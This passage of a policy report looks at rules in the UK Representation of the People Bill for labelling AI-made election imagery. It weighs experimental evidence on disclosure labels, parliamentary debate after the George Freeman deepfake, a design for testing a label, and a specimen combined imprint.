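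Drafters could make the remaining step easier by requiring a label on realistic images created or materially altered by any digital means, not only with AI. The investigator would then have to show that the picture was fabricated, but not which software the campaigner had used. A campaigner who admitted faking the picture also couldn't avoid the requirement by claiming to have done it by hand.

The hardest case is an AI-made picture of something real. If the clinic were derelict, visiting it would not show that the picture was AI-made, and John could have generated it on his own laptop and kept no records. A regulator would probably never prove that breach. But the picture would harm voters much less than a fake showing a well-kept clinic in ruins, so this gap in the rule would be tolerable.

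## Checking whether the mark helps voters

Voters might gain nothing from a labelling rule even if every campaigner obeyed it. A regulator that wants to test whether the rule helps them has to decide what benefit it expects. A mark can have four effects on a voter: she may notice it, understand it, trust the campaigner more or less because of it, or change her mind about the issue.

An imprint should be noticeable and tell voters who is responsible for a message, so that they can decide how far to trust it. Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Online political adverts*, quote a more ambitious government claim, that digital imprints would "strengthen public trust". That is a poor goal, because a voter who learns that a friendly local page belongs to a party she dislikes may reasonably trust it less.

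An AI label should also be noticeable, and should stop voters believing in an event that never happened. It need not change their opinion on the issue. If a voter sees that a picture of a derelict clinic is AI-generated, she should stop believing that the clinic's windows are broken, but the case for spending more on clinics hasn't changed. An experiment in which labels leave opinions unchanged therefore doesn't show that labels fail.

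Both marks can also help voters who never look at them, because journalists and regulators do. During the 2019 general election, journalists found that apparently independent groups, such as the Fair Tax Campaign, were promoting partisan messages and had close connections to parties. A reporter can start investigating a campaigner from a name and address. The Electoral Reform Society points out that if the campaigner is registered, people can also use the name to find the Electoral Commission's information on its donations and spending.

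Labels make AI-generated content easier to find and count. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) argue that researchers could not say what effect AI had on the 2024 US election because of gaps in the data, including poor advert disclosure. A label can help fill such gaps even if only one reporter or researcher reads it, whereas the other benefits depend on many voters reading it.

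### Most people miss a written notice

The largest experiment on whether people notice sponsor labels is a Dutch study, *Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels* (Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues, 2021). The researchers showed 2,424 people a trade union's video advert about the minimum wage and tested 17 labels or ways of using them. The written labels appeared in large white letters on black for ten seconds before, during or after the video, but most people missed most of them.

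The written notices that did better were modelled on EU and Irish proposals and contained enough information to fill two screens. A slight majority also noticed a dial showing how narrowly the advert was targeted. People noticed traffic lights showing whether the advert's claims were true, and a red or orange light made the advert less credible.

People who noticed a disclosure understood the advertiser's goals better than people who saw an advert without one. Those who missed the disclosure answered much like people who hadn't been shown one. But the researchers did not randomly assign who noticed it. Attentive people may be better both at spotting a disclosure and at working out what an advertiser wants, so the disclosure may explain only part of the difference.

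A later paper from the same team, *Shielding citizens?* (2024), avoids that problem by comparing whole groups, including people who noticed nothing. Among 1,331 participants, notices modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act and the proposed US Honest Ads Act made people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them. Only 30% remembered noticing the information, according to IJNet, a site for journalists.

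A smaller German experiment, *Empty Transparency?*, found that most people did not recall the disclosure and that it had no significant effect on credibility or trust. But the study had only 227 Facebook users in three groups, so it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, and an effect of that size would be large for a line of small print.

These notices were probably easier to see than many real ones. Coders in the 2024 audit of British imprints judged more than a third of them illegible. A graphic might help an AI label, which conveys only one fact, but no symbol can replace the names and address in an imprint.

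### An uninformative imprint can help a disguised campaign

Stafford and colleagues tested whether the named source of an advert affects British voters' trust in it. They took three real Facebook adverts, on climate change, sex education and shipbuilding, and changed the name, logo and "paid for by" line so that each appeared to come from Labour, the Conservatives or an unfamiliar group with no obvious party connection. They ran the experiment in July 2019 and repeated it that winter, analysing the answers of 201 and then 404 Labour and Conservative supporters.

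In the first run, people rated the same advert about one point higher on a seven-point trust scale when it carried their own party's badge rather than the opposing party's. They also rated an advert from an unfamiliar group as more trustworthy than one from the opposing party. The pattern was the same in the repeat, but the differences were smaller.

The shipbuilding advert shows how a campaign could exploit this. It really came from Keep Britain Afloat, a group linked to Labour through the trade union Unite. In the first run, Conservative supporters trusted the advert more under the group's name than under Labour's, and about as much as under their own party's.

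An imprint ought to expose such a campaign. In a further experiment with 1,108 participants, the adverts kept the unfamiliar groups' branding but carried one of five imprints. These named Labour, the Conservatives, a group affiliated to one of those parties, or only the unfamiliar group and a person at a London address.

The imprint made much less difference than the badge. Whether the imprint named the reader's own party or the opposing one had no statistically significant effect. But people trusted an advert slightly more when its imprint named only the unfamiliar group than when it named the party they opposed (p = 0.004). They also found the advert more interesting, but were not significantly more willing to click on it.

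The weak result may be partly due to visibility, since the badge showed the party's name in three places and the imprint showed it in one. The main comparison also included only 286 people, too few to detect a very small effect reliably. Every advert had an imprint, so the experiment cannot show whether an uninformative imprint is better or worse than none.

Even so, the result shows a weakness in what UK law requires. Most voters would learn nothing about the group's politics from "Promoted by Warren Pearce on behalf of Atmospheric Rescue", one of the imprints in the experiment. If a party backed the group, voters would be more likely to learn the party's name under the EU rule, which requires naming whoever controls the sponsor.

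### AI labels and persuasion

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of whether an AI label weakens an argument, reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

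| Comparison | Difference in support after reading, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | 0.11 higher | 1.73 lower to 1.96 higher |
| AI label against human label | 1.04 lower | 2.89 lower to 0.80 higher |

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The interval suggests that the AI label reduced this effect by less than a fifth, if at all, compared with no label. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Inattention does not explain these results, because 94.6% of the people given the AI label believed it.

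Older participants reacted more. Their support was 3.13 points lower after an AI-labelled message than after one credited to a human expert (95% interval 0.46 to 5.80). This is weaker evidence about labelling laws than it appears, because most such laws would leave human-written material unlabelled. The relevant comparison is between the AI label and no label.

The researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and "expert AI model" is a more flattering description than "made with AI". A label on a candidate's leaflet might have a different effect, because voters may already have firm views and the wording may be less flattering.

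In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 adults in Great Britain an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It did not significantly change support for the policy.

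The loss of perceived accuracy may fade as voters become more familiar with AI. It was about 0.24 points among people who had read nothing about AI beforehand, but only about 0.08 among those who had first read a short explanation of AI. The researchers ran the survey in mid-2024, and British voters have seen far more AI content since.

Both experiments suggest that a label on AI-written text would do little to make it less persuasive. They cannot show whether a label on a fake video would stop people believing what it depicts, which matters more for a rule limited to realistic images, audio and video.

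### Whether the label hurts the candidate

Researchers at New York University tested labels on adverts for invented candidates in county elections. About 1,000 people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Some adverts carried Michigan's wording, which says the video "has been manipulated by technical means", and others carried Florida's, which mentions generative AI. The rest had no label.

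Scott Brennen, who led the study, explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the labels lowered people's opinion of the candidate who had used AI. The drop was small and came from viewers judging candidates of their own party or of no stated party. Labels hardly changed their opinion of the other party's candidates because it was already so low. In attack adverts, the label lowered viewers' opinion only of the attacker.

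Up to 37% of participants remembered no wording about AI. When people saw Michigan's label and were asked which technology had produced the advert, they tended to choose video editing, much as they did when there was no label. A rule meant to tell voters about AI therefore has to require a label that includes the word "AI".

The American Association of Political Consultants' foundation found a similar penalty with a mock advert for mayor. It made one version without AI and another with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions, and showed each with and without a disclaimer. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the version made without AI. Viewers also paid closer attention. Larger type reduced trust more, while many people missed the smaller type.

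Consultants have an interest in showing that labels do harm, and the report gives no sample size. But putting the disclaimer on an advert made without AI was a useful test. The advert had no AI content for viewers to dislike, so the label itself must have caused the drop.

The penalty may be specific to candidates whom voters know little about. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) told American Democrats, Republicans and independents that candidates from one of the main parties had used AI to deceive voters. The 4,451 participants included a control group that read nothing. People disapproved of the deception, even by their own party, but their opinion of the party did not fall significantly. Participants read short descriptions and saw no labelled adverts, so the study did not test how they would react to a label on a screen.

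AI labels seem to harm product adverts less than political ones. In a 2026 study by the research company MediaScience, four kinds of label made viewers more aware that AI had made a video advert, and none harmed the advert's performance, according to TV Technology's *Study*. People may mind an artificial actor in a product advert less than an artificial scene in a politician's advert.

The main worry for a British drafter is that a little-known council candidate who honestly labels a harmless picture could lose more by it than a national party that labels a misleading one. That is another reason to exempt cartoons, sunny backgrounds and minor edits. However, the New York participants liked the narrow approach least, and preferred either labels on every use of AI or a ban on deceptive uses.

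### Unlabelled fakes may look more genuine

If voters learn that AI-made pictures carry a label, they may assume that a picture without one is real. A forger who ignores the rule would then be more likely to fool them because other people follow it.

The best evidence comes from warnings on false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed 5,271 people a set of headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a fact-checkers' warning, people judged the false headlines without one to be more accurate than a control group did. Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect, because people no longer took a missing mark as a sign that a headline had passed a check.

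An AI label is different because it does not mark anything as false. Wang and colleagues name the same danger for AI labels, but they could not test it because each participant saw only one article. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of people who saw an unlabelled message thought a human had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. So people do not automatically assume that a human wrote unlabelled text, but these participants had not just seen a series of labelled messages.

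A missing label can mislead only voters who have heard of the rule, and the risk probably grows with their confidence in it. Someone who thinks the Electoral Commission checks every picture, for example, may assume that an unlabelled one is genuine. Anyone publicising the label should therefore tell voters plainly that unlabelled pictures can also be fake. Content credentials on genuine photographs might help, as the "verified" marks did, but only if most genuine photographs had them.

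### Real recordings dismissed as fake

A politician caught on tape can falsely claim that AI made the recording. Researchers call the advantage of such a denial the "liar's dividend".

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians could regain support by claiming that true stories about them were misinformation. Across five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians involved. This claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but made little difference when they had seen it on video.

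That is reassuring about video but may be out of date, because the researchers did this work before convincing AI video was cheap and common. Denials that once sounded absurd may now seem reasonable. The researchers also did not test whether a labelling law makes such denials more believable.

A labelling rule could make it easier or harder for politicians to dismiss real recordings as fake. A councillor recorded insulting a constituent could claim that his opponents had faked the clip and broken the law by not labelling it. But reporters could ask him for evidence because the accusation is so specific, and the person who recorded him could produce the original file. Wang and colleagues found that seeing one AI label in a survey did not make people more worried about misinformation in general, but that may not hold for voters who see hundreds of labels during a campaign.

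### How to test a mark before requiring it

The Electoral Commission could test a label by showing voters a mock social media feed on their own phones. Everyone would scroll through the same dozen posts about invented candidates, including a genuine photograph and two AI-made fakes. One group would see no labels, and another would see a label on only one of the fakes, as would happen if a forger ignored the rule.

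The researchers would then ask people what they had noticed, what they thought the label meant, whether each event had happened and how much they trusted each candidate. The difference between the groups' answers about the labelled fake would measure the label's benefit. If the group that saw labels was more likely to believe the unlabelled fake, the label would have given false reassurance. If that group was less likely to believe the genuine photograph, the label would have made people doubt real content as well.

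The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the Commission wants to detect. For two groups in which proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ give a particular answer, the number in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Using 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. The percentages in the table are invented, except for the 30% in the first and third rows, which matches the share who remembered the Dutch notices.

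| What the test compares | Example | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing two versions of the label | 30% notice one, 40% the other | About 355 |
| Belief in the labelled fake, if everyone notices the label | Falls from 60% to 50% | About 385 |
| Belief in the labelled fake, if 30% notice the label | Falls from 60% to 57% | About 4,230 |
| Belief in the unlabelled fake | Rises from 50% to 53% | About 4,350 |

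The middle rows describe the same label with the same effect on anyone who notices it. When only three people in ten notice it, a 10-point effect shrinks to 3 points across the whole group, and the test needs 11 times as many people to detect it. The Commission should therefore start with several small tests of size, wording and position, and run the large test only on a label that most people notice. Eye-tracking could help in the small tests, because some people see a label and then forget it. *Invisible transparency* used eye-tracking to compare advert disclaimers with only 177 participants.

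The large test would need about 8,700 people in two groups. Gallegos and colleagues lost 7% of their participants to a failed attention check, and at that rate the Commission would have to recruit about 9,400. A smaller survey could easily miss a 3-point rise in belief in unlabelled fakes, and ministers might then wrongly conclude that the label had no side effects. If the Commission wanted separate results for older voters, it would need a full-sized sample of them too.

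Before it sees any results, it should also publish the standard the label must meet. For example, it might require that at least half of phone users notice the label, that most of them understand it, and that belief in unlabelled fakes rises by no more than 3 points. It could be confident of meeting the last limit only if the whole confidence interval for the rise lay below 3 points; finding no statistically significant rise would not be enough.

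The Commission should survey voters before the rule takes effect, to get the baseline that evaluators of digital imprints lacked, and again after the first election under the rule.

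## Adding an AI statement to the UK imprint

Section 41 of the Elections Act 2022 lists what a digital imprint must contain. Parliament could require an AI label by adding one item to that list, and an opposition MP proposed this in April 2026. The government refused, mainly because it thinks nobody can reliably tell what AI has made. That is a weak argument against this rule, though it is a good one against some rules on deepfakes.

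### The George Freeman video

Much of the debate in Parliament goes back to a fake video from October 2025 in which George Freeman, the Conservative MP for Mid Norfolk, seemed to defect to Reform UK. He described it in a Commons speech in March 2026, which is on the UK Parliament record. The video showed him in his Westminster office, wearing his usual tank top and saying that his party had let the country down. People were calling him names before he knew the video existed. When he complained to Meta, the company told him the video didn't breach any of its guidelines.

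The Metropolitan Police found no crime, but Freeman said the police and prosecutors had encouraged him to bring a test case. He said he would have had to show psychological damage, and that he would not tell his constituents that he "cannot take a joke". He was probably describing the false communications offence in the Online Safety Act 2023, which applies only if the sender intended "non-trivial psychological or physical harm". Someone who fakes a defection may want to confuse voters or embarrass a party, and not care whether the MP is distressed.

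Section 106 of the 1983 Act, on false statements about candidates, would probably not have helped either, though it looks more relevant. Freeman was an MP at the time, not a candidate, and the next general election need not take place until August 2029. The High Court also read the section narrowly in the 2010 case in which the Labour MP Phil Woolas lost his seat, ruling that it covers attacks on a candidate's personal character or conduct but not on their political position. A claim that someone has changed party would seem to concern their political position.

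Parliament could settle Full Fact's doubt about whether section 106 covers deepfakes by adding that a statement includes images and recordings. Extending the section to sitting MPs or to political conduct would be a much bigger step, because courts would then have to judge far more ordinary political argument.

Another election offence, undue influence, covers acts designed to deceive voters about how an election is being run. It might apply to a video like one from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, in which a fake Catherine Connolly announced that the vote was cancelled and that she was withdrawing. Connolly still won, but Ball reports that the Electoral Commission's chief executive said a similar video in Britain would "move a significant amount of votes".

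Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill (Seventh sitting)* (2026) records a proposal by the Labour MP Emily Darlington that ministers publish guidance on how both offences apply to AI-generated content. Samantha Dixon, then the minister responsible for the Bill, replied that platforms already had to deal with illegal election content and that Ofcom, the communications regulator, was the right body to advise them. But she accepted that there were "potential issues" with section 106 and said the government was reviewing it. Until that review ends, platforms have to apply an offence whose scope the government considers uncertain.

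### Four ways to require a label

Full Fact wants a marker on all campaign material that alters a politician's voice or appearance. The marker would name the promoter and the person and party the material is published for, and state that the content has been digitally altered. Campaigners who left it off would face civil sanctions. It would apply to leaflets as well as posts, and a regulator would not have to prove which software the campaigner used. But a false picture of a derelict clinic would not need the marker, because it shows no politician.

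Lisa Smart, a Liberal Democrat MP, proposed the addition to section 41. Her new clause 18 would have required a statement that AI had been used whenever digital campaign material included images, audio or video that generative AI had made or materially altered. John would have needed the statement if he posted the clinic picture online, but not if he printed it on a leaflet. According to the Green MP Ellie Chowns, the Electoral Commission's briefing for MPs also said that digital and non-digital material need similar rules.

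A less obvious weakness of Smart's clause is that the AI statement would follow the same placement rules as the rest of the imprint, because the clause adds to the list in section 41. A campaigner could put the statement a click away whenever including it in the material was not reasonably practicable. In the 2024 audit, about half of the imprints were outside the material, and many campaigners would probably have put the AI statement there too.

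Darlington's new clause 28 would also have required the name of the AI system. The clause is the closest the British debate has come to bringing back the printer's entry. Unlike Smart's clause, it would have covered text, but it applied only to material "generated wholly" by AI, so John could arguably have avoided it by typing his own headline over the picture. More usefully, if ministers prescribed a form for the information, platforms' software would have had to be able to read it and show the details to users. The system's name could then have gone in the file, where investigators need it, without taking up space on the screen.

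The Electoral Commission has suggested that platforms should require labels on AI-altered content during election periods, which would apply to people whom imprint law does not cover. This matters because the rules for campaigners might not have covered the Freeman video. If a private citizen posted it unpaid and on his own behalf, it needed no imprint, so Smart's clause would not have required an AI statement. If someone had paid Meta to promote it, it would already have needed an imprint, because the rule on paid adverts covers material about elected office-holders all year round.

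Freeman asked instead for a law to protect every citizen from having their identity stolen. An offence of publishing a fake recording with intent to deceive voters would be narrower and easier to reconcile with free expression. It would have to protect sitting politicians as well as candidates to cover a case like Freeman's.

### The government's objections

Smart's clause had support from several parties. Chowns backed it, and the Conservative spokesman promised his party's votes, saying, "If we use AI, we should be honest about it". Dixon, speaking for the government, opposed it. She agreed that voters need help to judge whether campaign material is authentic, but said there was "not yet a reliable or widely adopted technical basis" for determining when AI had made or materially altered something.

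The government gave a similar answer in the Lords on 30 November 2026, when it rejected peers' calls for a ban on deepfakes of politicians. Mortimer reports that the Labour peer Baroness Hazarika cited the Freeman and Connolly videos.

The argument against a ban is strong. Platforms would have to find deepfakes among millions of posts, and because current detectors make errors, they would also remove genuine recordings, perhaps in the last days of a campaign. Requiring platforms to label AI content has the same weakness, although mislabelling a genuine recording does less damage than removing it.

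A duty on campaigners is different because they can comply without a detector. Parliament already requires imprints to name anyone "on behalf of" whom material is published, even though there is no reliable technical test for who that is. If a party secretly asks an influencer to post a video, neither viewers nor software can tell from the video itself. The law still requires the party's name, and an investigator who suspects a breach has to look for messages and invoices.

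The lack of a test makes the rule harder to enforce. Dixon worried that this could make campaigners less likely to comply, which is a reasonable concern if honest candidates lose trust by labelling their pictures while dishonest ones go unpunished for not labelling theirs. The best response is to limit the duty to realistic fakes, where the harm is greatest and an investigator can often check whether the event shown took place.

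Her other objections were mostly about drafting:

- **Trivial or unknown uses of AI.** She said a campaigner could commit an offence even where the use of AI was "trivial, automated or outside the campaigner's knowledge or control". This is a fair criticism of Smart's clause, which would cover an AI-made sunny street in the background of an advert. A narrower trigger would exempt the street, and a defence for campaigners who had made reasonable checks would protect one whose designer concealed the use of AI.
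- **Criminal liability.** Dixon objected that the clause would create a new criminal offence. But later in the same sitting she explained that the Bill would close an "enforcement gap" by extending civil sanctions to offences concerning candidates. A fine from the Electoral Commission could be the normal penalty for a missing AI statement too.
- **People who republish material.** She wanted more thought about their liability. The existing exemption for people who share a post unaltered would work here too.
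- **A definition that dates.** Smart defined generative AI as a machine-based system that can generate new images, audio or video from human-defined prompts or objectives. Dixon thought any such definition could soon be obsolete. Parliament could avoid defining AI by describing the result instead, as digitally made or altered content that a reasonable person could mistake for a genuine recording.

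An MP on the committee raised an objection that I think is better than any of these. He feared a "may contain nuts" solution, in which campaigners protect themselves by stating on every post that it may contain AI-generated imagery. They would comply, but voters would learn nothing about any particular post. Banning the word "may" would not be enough, because a campaigner could still put "made with AI" on everything. The wording therefore has to be something that would be false on a genuine photograph.

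Dixon's alternative was a taskforce on best practice for labelling AI-generated content, which the science and technology secretary had announced. She said its interim report was due in autumn 2026 and offered to pass on the committee's concerns. However, Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that peers were asking in July about the disbandment of that minister's department. Best practice also would not bind a campaigner who wanted to hide the use of AI.

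### How far the Bill has got

The Representation of the People Bill was introduced in the Commons on 12 February 2026, according to its UK Parliament page. It had its second reading there on 2 March, and its report stage and third reading on 2 September. Peers gave it a second reading on 14 September after several hours of debate, according to The Cambridge Town Owl's *The Representation of the People Bill* (2026).

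In early December the Bill is in committee in the Lords. UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) shows that this is a committee of the whole House, so any peer can take part. A report stage and third reading follow, and the Commons must then agree to any changes the Lords have made. Peers usually save their votes for the report stage, so an AI statement could still be added.

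Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, told MPs in March that the Bill "falls significantly short of its original aims" (Full Fact, 2026). If peers don't add a labelling duty, campaigners may have to wait years for another elections bill. If peers do add one, the Commission should have time to test the wording before the next general election, though probably not before the local elections of May 2027.

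### A specimen combined imprint

Suppose Jane Smith is standing for the House of Commons in Airdrie. A week before polling day, John produces a realistic AI-made video of the sitting MP telling guests at a private dinner that he would happily close the local clinic. The MP voted to cut the clinic's budget, but the dinner and the remark are invented. A combined imprint for the video could read:

> The events in this AI-made video did not happen.
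>
> Promoted by John Smith, 110 High Street, Airdrie, on behalf of Jane Smith, 112 High Street, Airdrie.

The first line includes "AI" because viewers in the New York experiment took Michigan's vaguer wording to mean ordinary video editing. Full Fact's "digitally altered" could be misunderstood too. The second sentence states what the Glasgow Southside candidate's "illustrative" label left out. It also addresses the "may contain nuts" problem, where campaigns label genuine content as a precaution. John could put "made with AI" on a genuine photograph of his candidate, Jane, at a school gate, but he would be lying about her if he added that the visit never happened.

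The second sentence must change with the content. For a clone of Jane's voice reading her own speech, it could be "Jane Smith wrote these words but did not record them." For an AI picture of a clinic that really is derelict, it could be "This is not a photograph of the clinic." The law should fix the opening words and require the rest to state accurately what is not genuine. If John had faked the video without AI, the statement would begin "Digitally made video", and the sentence about the events would stay the same.

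The AI statement is 43 characters long, and the names and addresses total 100. If capital letters are 3% of the picture's width, a line holds about 45 characters in an ordinary typeface. The AI statement therefore fits on one line, which can stay on screen throughout, while the names and addresses need three. The names and addresses could appear for ten seconds at the end, because viewers who miss them can go back, but anyone who misses the AI statement may leave believing the dinner happened.

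I would put the imprint and the AI statement in separate sections of the law, though voters would see them as one notice. The AI statement should apply to print and always be visible without a click. Omitting it should carry a higher penalty when the omission makes a fake convincing. Keeping the duties separate would also let Parliament extend the AI statement to more people later without forcing private citizens to publish their names and addresses.

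### The same video from five publishers

The table assumes that each publisher posts the same video a week before the general election. The registered campaigner pays to run it as an advert, and the other four post it without paying. Once the Bill is in force, the AI statement applies to everyone whose post needs an imprint.

| Publisher | What present law requires | What the Bill would add | What the combined imprint would add | Who could be penalised |
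|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Names and addresses of promoter and candidate | No new details, but the Electoral Commission becomes the main enforcer | AI statement | Agent as promoter, and candidate as principal |
| Registered campaigner buying an advert | Name and address of promoter, and of any principal | A higher maximum fine | AI statement | The campaigner, and any principal |
| Unregistered group | Nothing, unless it posts for someone on the statutory list | Names and addresses | AI statement | The group, if it is the promoter, and any principal |
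| Private individual acting on her own behalf | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody under these rules |
| Anonymous account abroad | Nothing, if an individual or unregistered group runs it on their own behalf | Names and addresses, if a campaign group runs it | AI statement, if a campaign group runs it | The group in theory, but probably nobody in practice |

The rule would work best on the candidate. John knows how he made the video, his name is on it, and Jane could lose her seat over a serious breach. He might also decide not to publish the video, because labelling its events as invented would make it a much weaker attack, and he could make the point more effectively by quoting the MP's real vote. If the label discourages him from making the fake at all, voters benefit without having to read anything.

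The registered campaigner has less to lose because it is not standing for office, but its advert leaves a record of payment. If it spent £20,000 promoting the video and Parliament copied Colorado's formula, the penalty for leaving off the AI statement would be at least £2,000.

The Bill makes the most difference to the unregistered group. An AI statement attached to the imprint would cover only those who need an imprint, so without the Bill a residents' association could post the video with neither names nor an AI statement. The Bill would require the association to include both.

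The association might then ask a member to post the video from her personal account. If she does so on its behalf, the post still needs the association's name and the AI statement, but it needs neither if she found the video herself and posted it only because she liked it. The two posts could look identical, so an investigator would have to find out whether anyone had asked her. This seems a more likely way to get around the rule than deliberate forgery, because people in the association could tell themselves they were only sharing something with a friend.

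The private individual stays exempt online until she pays the platform to promote her post. Even £10 would make it a paid advert, which would need the full notice. If she printed a still from the video on a poster, current law would require a printed imprint, and she would also need the AI statement if Parliament extended it to print. Her online exemption leaves a convincing fake unlabelled, but that is a matter for the separate offence of deceiving voters.

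Even a well-drafted labelling duty would achieve very little against the anonymous account abroad. Investigators could ask the platform who runs it, but the account's details may be false and its owner may be beyond the reach of a British fine. If a foreign state is behind the video, the foreign interference offence in the National Security Act 2023 fits the conduct better than a labelling offence would, though finding the culprit would be just as difficult. In the week before polling, the most useful response would be to warn the MP quickly so that he can tell voters there was no dinner, which is the purpose of the Commission's planned three-hour alerts.
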